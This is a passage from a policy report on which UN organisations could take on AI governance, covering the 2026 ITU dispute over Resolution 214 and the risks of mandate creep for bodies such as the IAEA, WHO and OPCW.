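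### What the United States objects to

The United States has resisted a UN role in governing AI more firmly than any other large power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel can only write reports, so the United States evidently objects to much more than inspections and binding rules.

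The United States has been more supportive of technical work. It and Canada were among the governments that proposed Resolution 214 in 2022. Two years later it helped write Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), on ITU standards for AI in telecommunications. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reports that Arielle Roth, a senior Commerce Department official, supported the re-election of ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, while promising to oppose a regulatory role for the agency.

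Governments have taken this position before. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, more than 50 countries, including the United States and much of Europe, voted against treaty changes that they thought would extend the ITU's control to the internet. *Why the next UN tech election matters*, from the American think tank CEPA, warned that Russia, China and others would use the next big ITU conference to seek a larger remit, including a treaty process on AI. One of its two authors had worked on American telecoms policy for almost 20 years. The paper argued that Washington should resist, but warned that the United States would find itself "out of the conversation" if it reflexively rejected certain phrases.

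### The contest in Doha

That conference, the Plenipotentiary, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. ITU's members hold one every four years to elect its leaders, agree on its budget and revise its resolutions. They can also amend its founding treaties, but the Internet Society expected no amendments this time, so the dispute over AI was only about a resolution.

A week before the opening, CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, drew attention to one of 287 contributions from governments, a United States proposal to amend Resolution 214. The proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU from doing work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

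The first change came from American domestic policy. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI, and American diplomats were presumably following it. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023. A resolution on using "super intelligence" to run telephone networks more efficiently would have puzzled other governments, and a strict reader might conclude that ordinary AI was no longer within ITU's remit.

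The proposed ban mattered more than the new name. Resolution 214 does not address governance, so ITU has been free to rely on other resolutions. An explicit ban could have ended ITU's governance course and made it very awkward for ITU to help run the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly could not simply have overruled the ban, because ITU is a separate organisation whose members decide what it does.

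Five other proposals addressed the same resolution: one each from the African regional group, the Arab regional group, the European telecoms conference (CEPT) and Australia, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. CircleID describes all five as modest. This is some evidence against the fear that China would use the resolution to start treaty talks on AI, though governments could have raised the idea elsewhere on the agenda.

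The European Union settled its position in June, months before the American proposal became public. In *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the Council of the EU agrees with the United States that ITU should stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies' work. But the Council also supports ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric AI", and it wants results consistent with frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. Promoting trustworthy AI would be difficult under a ban on supporting ethics. The Internet Society took a position between the two, accepting ITU studies of AI if they were technical and did not duplicate other standards bodies' work.

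Of ITU's 194 members, 179 took part in the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the adopted resolutions. Pham's (2026) *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* reports that she won 164 of 173 votes. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that ITU had restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users. Outsiders could therefore learn what had happened to Resolution 214 only from the agency's summary.

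According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, governments agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support the development of international AI standards, and help developing countries build skills. The 2022 resolution already covered efficient networks and help for developing countries. The emphasis on security, interoperability and standards is new compared with that resolution's main instructions, although ITU was already doing such work.

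The summary refers to "AI", which suggests that the American name did not prevail, but a press office might use the familiar term whatever the resolution says. The summary does not mention governance, regulation or ethics, so the ban may have passed or failed, or negotiators may have agreed to leave the subject out. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of ITU's AI work. That seems fair for technical standards and training, but the public summary gives ITU no role in supervising AI developers.

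### Guterres's call for oversight

Four days before the Doha conference closed, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

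The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. But much of the agenda concerned access to AI. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic amount of computing power, and the closing Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

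At the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres repeated his call for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies that build these systems. He told governments to use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation, Xinhua reported.

Guterres doesn't name a body to carry out the oversight in either report of these speeches. The Dialogue and the Panel could help governments agree on what to check, but they have no inspectors and no right to see an unreleased model. He cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies whose makers are held accountable for what they build. Those examples don't settle which body should oversee AI, because national regulators license aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, while international bodies mostly write standards or check on states. His second and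 last term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to choose a host, or persuade governments to choose one, in the remaining eleven months.

### Why agencies want AI mandates

Money is part of the reason UN agencies claim AI. An AI programme gives an agency something to offer donors when its ordinary income is flat. The EU's position for Doha was that members' basic contribution to ITU should not rise, even with inflation. In March 2026 ITU asked its members for additional funding for AI. Donors also pay for particular projects. Japan funds workshops on AI standards in Asia, and Google's charitable arm is a partner in a plan for AI clubs in African schools.

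AI also brings ITU attention. ITU and its partners drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries to AI for Good and a related event in 2025. ITU told its Council that the programme creates "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility". During the Doha conference, ITU also took AI into climate policy by announcing a voluntary pledge with the presidency of the UN climate summit to measure and reduce AI's environmental footprint (ITU, 2026).

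Visibility matters more to agencies when they fear for their future. Under the UN80 reform, which Guterres began in 2025 amid a shortage of funds, the UN is cutting posts and looking for tasks to merge. His proposals that September included closing UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, and studying mergers between other bodies. An agency that can show it is indispensable on AI is presumably harder to close, so giving up an AI project to another agency is risky.

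Self-interest doesn't explain all of this, because many governments want the help. Egypt proposed the 2025 resolution on AI in telecoms development, which instructs ITU to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that negotiators needed 12 formal sessions over more than ten days to reach agreement, so the members clearly cared about the text. The rise from 406 to 729 projects may also partly reflect better counting.

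### How bad is duplication?

The harm from overlapping mandates depends on the task. If ITU and UNESCO both train officials from the same ministry, they waste some money and the officials' time. Conflicting technical standards could do more damage. If ITU and another standards body adopted incompatible ways for an AI agent to prove its identity, a bank using one system might be unable to tell whether an agent certified under the other was genuine. ITU works with ISO and IEC to avoid such conflicts, and they maintain a shared database of more than 800 AI standards and publications. The database can reveal a conflict, but the bodies still have to agree on which standard to change.

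Duplication would be worst in incident reporting. A company that discovered that its model had been stolen should not have to work out which of three UN offices to call, or send each a different form. Competing offices might also withhold warnings from one another to protect their sources. A single office for receiving reports would be better, even if other agencies helped interpret them.

Scientific assessment benefits more from having several bodies involved. WHO's doctors can study whether chatbots harm their users, and the Scientific Panel can check that work against evidence from other fields. If one body is too close to AI companies or too afraid of a large donor, another may publish what the first left out.

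Having several bodies also makes it harder for one government to block all UN work on AI. ITU's members usually try to decide by consensus, which gives a determined large member considerable influence over a text. The General Assembly can vote, and it appointed the Scientific Panel over American opposition. But having several bodies also lets governments choose the forum that suits them. A government that dislikes UNESCO's positions on AI ethics can insist that AI is a technical matter for ITU, and then try to stop ITU from discussing ethics.

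The present overlap looks wasteful rather than dangerous, because nearly all the work is advice, research and training. It would become more serious if governments added binding duties without first deciding who was responsible for them.

### What room is left

The IAEA and WHO would have little reason to produce a general assessment of AI now that the Scientific Panel exists. They could still give the panel evidence it would struggle to collect itself, such as how much a model helps with a step in making a pathogen. The CTBTO has less to add because its data concern explosions.

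ITU, ISO and IEC already set general technical standards for AI, and they are far ahead of the IAEA, CTBTO and WHO outside nuclear plants and medicine. Even more organisations offer assistance with AI. ITU alone offers courses, competitions and a shared platform of data, models and computing power. A health ministry might still prefer WHO's advice on medical AI, and a nuclear regulator might prefer the IAEA's.

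Which UN body should handle AI incident reports is a more open question. Guterres has asked for transparency without saying who should receive the reports. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told it about activity that had targeted its system over 16,000 times, according to Arete News. WHO has the most experience of running a global alert system, but ITU could also claim the role because of its work on cybersecurity and emergency communications.

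None of the UN bodies described here counts AI chips or inspects data centres, so the IAEA would have no established rival in the UN system for either task. But that is mainly because governments have not asked any UN body to do this work. The United States voted against a panel that only writes reports, and would presumably resist UN inspectors much harder.

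## What would AI work do to the host body's original job?

If governments gave AI work to the IAEA, the CTBTO or WHO, those organisations would still have to track uranium, listen for nuclear tests and respond to epidemics. Critics worry that AI work would weaken their existing work. They often call this mandate creep or mission creep, although people also use those terms for almost any expansion they oppose.

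### What counts as mandate creep

*Mandate creep* is the gradual growth of an organisation's tasks beyond what its members clearly agreed to or funded. In an agreed expansion, members knowingly take on something new, as they did with the two accident treaties after Chernobyl. Reinterpretation applies existing words to new circumstances, as the IAEA's Board did with its safeguards agreements in 1992. Sinclair's *To Reform the World* uses "mission creep" more broadly, for organisations that expand their powers without formally amending their treaties. By that definition, the Board's decision would count as creep, even though governments made it openly.

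Members often disagree about whether a change gives a body new powers or makes better use of its old ones. In the dispute over the state-level concept, Russia took the first view and the IAEA's secretariat took the second.

A host body could drift into AI work from an uncontroversial start. The IAEA, for example, might write guidance on AI in reactor control rooms, which its Statute covers. Its staff might then advise technology companies that buy small reactors for their data centres, comment on the security of the servers, and start collecting reports of AI failures there. Because each step would be small, the Board might not discuss the work until the agency had a dozen AI specialists and no agreed budget for them.

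### What researchers have found

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) argues that the officials of international organisations gain power independent of the governments that created them, through their rules and expertise. They decide what counts as "development", for example, or who is a "refugee". Devotion to rules can also make an organisation neglect its main purpose, and member governments often fail to punish or close it. The article draws on case studies, including work on the World Bank and the UN refugee agency. It explains why mission creep is possible but does not measure how common it is.

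Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, criticized it in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2001). According to Global Policy Forum, she complained that the Bank had replaced an operational mission with "an unachievable vision" of conquering global poverty. She wrote that it had become so complex that it was hard to believe anyone could manage it, and she wanted it to return to its basic work.

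Nina Hall's 2016 book *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change* compares how the UN refugee agency, the International Organization for Migration and the UN Development Programme took up climate change. The refugee agency, whose authority rests on a treaty protecting a defined group of people, was more cautious than the migration organisation, which depends on project funding. If the same pattern holds within the IAEA, its safeguards staff would be warier of AI than the staff who run its assistance projects.

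*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026), the largest study, uses 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations to track what their staff work on. Liu checked whether the largest economy in each organisation had made AI a priority after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Where it had, the share of advertised work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to organisations far removed from the subject, such as the UN's HIV programme. There was no significant change elsewhere. Climate work followed a similar pattern, and development organisations in which the United States was the largest economy cut their climate work in the year after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

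The AI result needs some caution, partly because few advertisements mentioned AI specifically, so Liu combined it with telecommunications. Liu also classed the United States and China as countries that had not made international AI governance a priority, although both had mentioned AI in their UN speeches. That judgement seems reasonable, but it affects which organisations fit the theory. The United States is the largest economy in the IAEA and the CTBTO, so on Liu's account neither secretariat has much reason to move into AI on its own initiative, which is consistent with Grossi's lack of enthusiasm for "AI governance".

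### Four ways AI work could do harm

The simplest harm is that AI would take money and attention from the original job. Liu notes that staff numbers at UN organisations grow by only about 3 per cent a year, so a large increase in one kind of work must partly displace others. An official with experience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Liu that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists. The IAEA already works on more than energy, which accounts for only about 60 per cent of its advertised work, with the rest on subjects such as health and farming. An AI inspectorate of the size Shavit estimated would need almost as many inspectors as the agency had for all its nuclear work in 2021. If members did not pay for the AI inspectors separately, inspections of uranium plants would suffer.

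Disputes over AI could also spread to subjects on which governments still cooperate. The IAEA's budget needs a two-thirds majority, so a group of members angry about an AI inspection could hold up money for nuclear safeguards. American senators who dislike international control of AI would have another reason to reject the test-ban treaty if the CTBTO took on AI. A government might be slower to tell WHO about an outbreak if WHO was also investigating one of its AI companies.

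Donors could steer the organisation by tying their money to particular AI projects, much as they already shape the IAEA's nuclear security work. AI companies would be especially awkward donors, because the organisation might have to judge their products. Liu's evidence on donor influence is mixed. Across 90 organisations, tied money for climate work did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later, which suggests that officials often act before donors do. But the test covered only climate work, and it measured hiring, not whether donors had softened reports.

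AI work could also damage the organisation's technical reputation. Governments believe the IAEA about uranium because its inspectors can measure it. If the agency declared an AI model safe and criminals then used the model to attack hospitals, a country accused of hiding uranium would cite that mistake to dispute the accusation.

An organisation can borrow expertise it lacks. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* describes how UNESCO officials with no expertise in bioethics moved into the field before anyone else by bringing in outside specialists. However, according to the study, this is likely to work only when states are not deadlocked over the policy, and states are deeply divided over AI. Testing frontier models also takes permanent staff and access to the models, whereas outside specialists can draft ethical standards in a few meetings.

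### The case for taking on new work

Some officials would reply that an organisation that never changes can also fail at its original job, because governments lose interest in it. The IMF faced this in the 2000s, when fewer countries wanted its loans and a former French finance minister called it "a factory to produce paper". Its managers responded by taking up trade and oil, and later climate and health. A senior official at the International Labour Organization likewise saw climate as the organisation's future.

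WHO has lost its largest donor, and the CTBTO has spent thirty years preparing for a treaty that may never take effect. AI work could attract money and able recruits to such bodies, much as tsunami warning has given the CTBTO's members a practical reason to value its network in the meantime. It might also improve the original work, since engineers hired to examine data centres could help protect the IAEA's cameras from hackers.

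Liu found that an organisation that expands its work does not automatically get more money, and can annoy the governments its officials hope to please. American officials told the IMF to concentrate on economics in both 2023 and 2025, even though the president in 2023 supported climate cooperation. It would therefore be safer for a struggling organisation to hire AI staff only after members had committed several years of funding.

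### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons. For years its investigators could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits, usually Syrian government forces, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain and ten other countries then asked for a special session of the OPCW's members.

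The session met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June 2018. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records a vote even on the agenda. Members rejected five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, and then voted 82 to 24 to adopt Britain's proposal that the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, China, India and South Africa voted against it. The proposal easily won the required two-thirds of votes cast, but 111 of the 193 members did not vote for it.

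Russia's objection was legal as well as political. Speaking for the Russian delegation, Kalamanov (2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*) argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, and that members could create that mandate only by amending the treaty. He also claimed that blaming a state was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to take coercive measures.

The legal scholar Orakhelashvili (2020) agrees in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the decision went beyond the members' powers. He argues that verifying whether a state has declared its weapons truthfully is a different task from establishing who used them in a war. But he rejects part of Russia's case, because identifying who was responsible is not in itself coercion. He also accepts that the treaty describes the OPCW's tasks broadly. Since the treaty forbids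 using chemical weapons, identifying the user is at least close to checking compliance. An AI mandate for the IAEA would be much easier to challenge, because the IAEA's Statute has nothing comparable about AI.

The dispute soon spread to the OPCW's ordinary business. In November 2018, Russia and Iran opposed a budget that included money for the new investigators, and members approved it by 99 votes to 27. It was the first time members had voted on a budget, according to Gulf Times' *chemical arms body wins more funding*. The treaty's five-yearly review conference also ended without an agreed final document for the first time, according to Sanders-Zakre (2019), *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*. The next conference, in 2023, also ended without one.

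The new power led to a first report in 2020, which held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks, and a second report, which blamed it for another. Members then voted in April 2021 to suspend Syria's privileges, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

Opposition to the budget also shrank. The Trench's *OPCW* reports that twelve states voted against it in late 2021 and eight in 2023. *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), from FDD, an American think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, finds that Russia forced fewer votes over this period. So the organisation kept working, but it now had to outvote a minority on matters that members used to settle by consensus.

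The 2018 decision does not explain all of this. Relations were already poor after the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Britain that March, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made them worse. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

A government that votes for a new task may not keep paying for the old ones. The OPCW's most urgent problem in 2026 was a budget shortfall. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that a quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing, largely because the United States, which had supported the new power, had not paid in full. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria.

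### Terrorist financing in October 2001

The Financial Action Task Force expanded its mandate much more easily. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. At a special meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, its members added terrorist financing to its work and adopted eight recommendations. They called on governments to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and require banks to report suspicious payments.

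The shock of the attacks helped, and so did the nature of the task. Banks could look for terrorists' money with much the same customer records and reports that they used against launderers. The Security Council had already ordered every country to act against terrorist financing, so the Task Force was filling in details. The Task Force also had no founding treaty that critics could accuse it of breaching. Its members were setting rules for everyone, whereas the OPCW's new investigators were expected to accuse a particular member with a powerful ally.

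The Task Force's membership also mattered. In 2001 it had 29 member governments, mostly rich democracies. Russia, China, India and South Africa, which all opposed the OPCW decision in 2018, had not yet joined. Some disputes came only later, when charities complained that governments were using the new rules to restrict them.

For AI, common advice on securing model weights would be closer to the Task Force's new work, and an inspection that might accuse the United States or China closer to the OPCW's. But even the advice would be harder to agree on at the IAEA or WHO, where all four of those countries have a vote.

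### Ways to protect the original job

A separate AI department would give the new staff their own managers and make it clearer that nuclear inspectors were not judging AI models. It would do little to stop political disputes from spreading between departments, because they would all answer to the same Director General and governing body. Outsiders might also ignore the distinction between departments if the AI reports carried the IAEA's name.

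Members could also ring-fence the budget, so that AI work could not use money meant for nuclear or health work. Deciding who pays is difficult. The OPCW funded its new investigators partly from the regular budget, which gave Russia a reason to oppose the whole budget. Voluntary funding would have removed that reason but made the investigators dependent on donors. A ring-fence also doesn't help much if a large member stops paying its dues altogether.

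An expiry date would let members end an AI programme that was damaging the host body, provided that no single state could block its renewal. Russia's veto ended the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria. According to The Trench, a website on disarmament, the veto came after the investigators had held Syria responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Renewal by majority vote would be safer, though inspectors might still go easy on governments whose votes they needed. The Financial Action Task Force worked under fixed-term mandates for three decades before its members made it permanent in 2019, so a programme with an expiry date can last when members broadly agree.

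A separate agreement would limit the duties, costs and votes to states that chose to join. This would answer Russia's complaint that a vote had imposed obligations members never accepted. States outside the agreement could still object to the host body lending its staff and name.

The strongest protection for the host body's original job is for the AI organisation to share its premises but not its governance. The Financial Action Task Force has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but its own members decide what it does. An AI organisation could similarly rent offices from the IAEA in Vienna, use its payroll and secure laboratories, and pay its inspectors to train new staff. The IAEA's Board would not have to vote on AI, and a mistake about an AI model would be less likely to reduce trust in the agency's findings on uranium. But governments would save much less time than they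 had hoped to by using an existing body.
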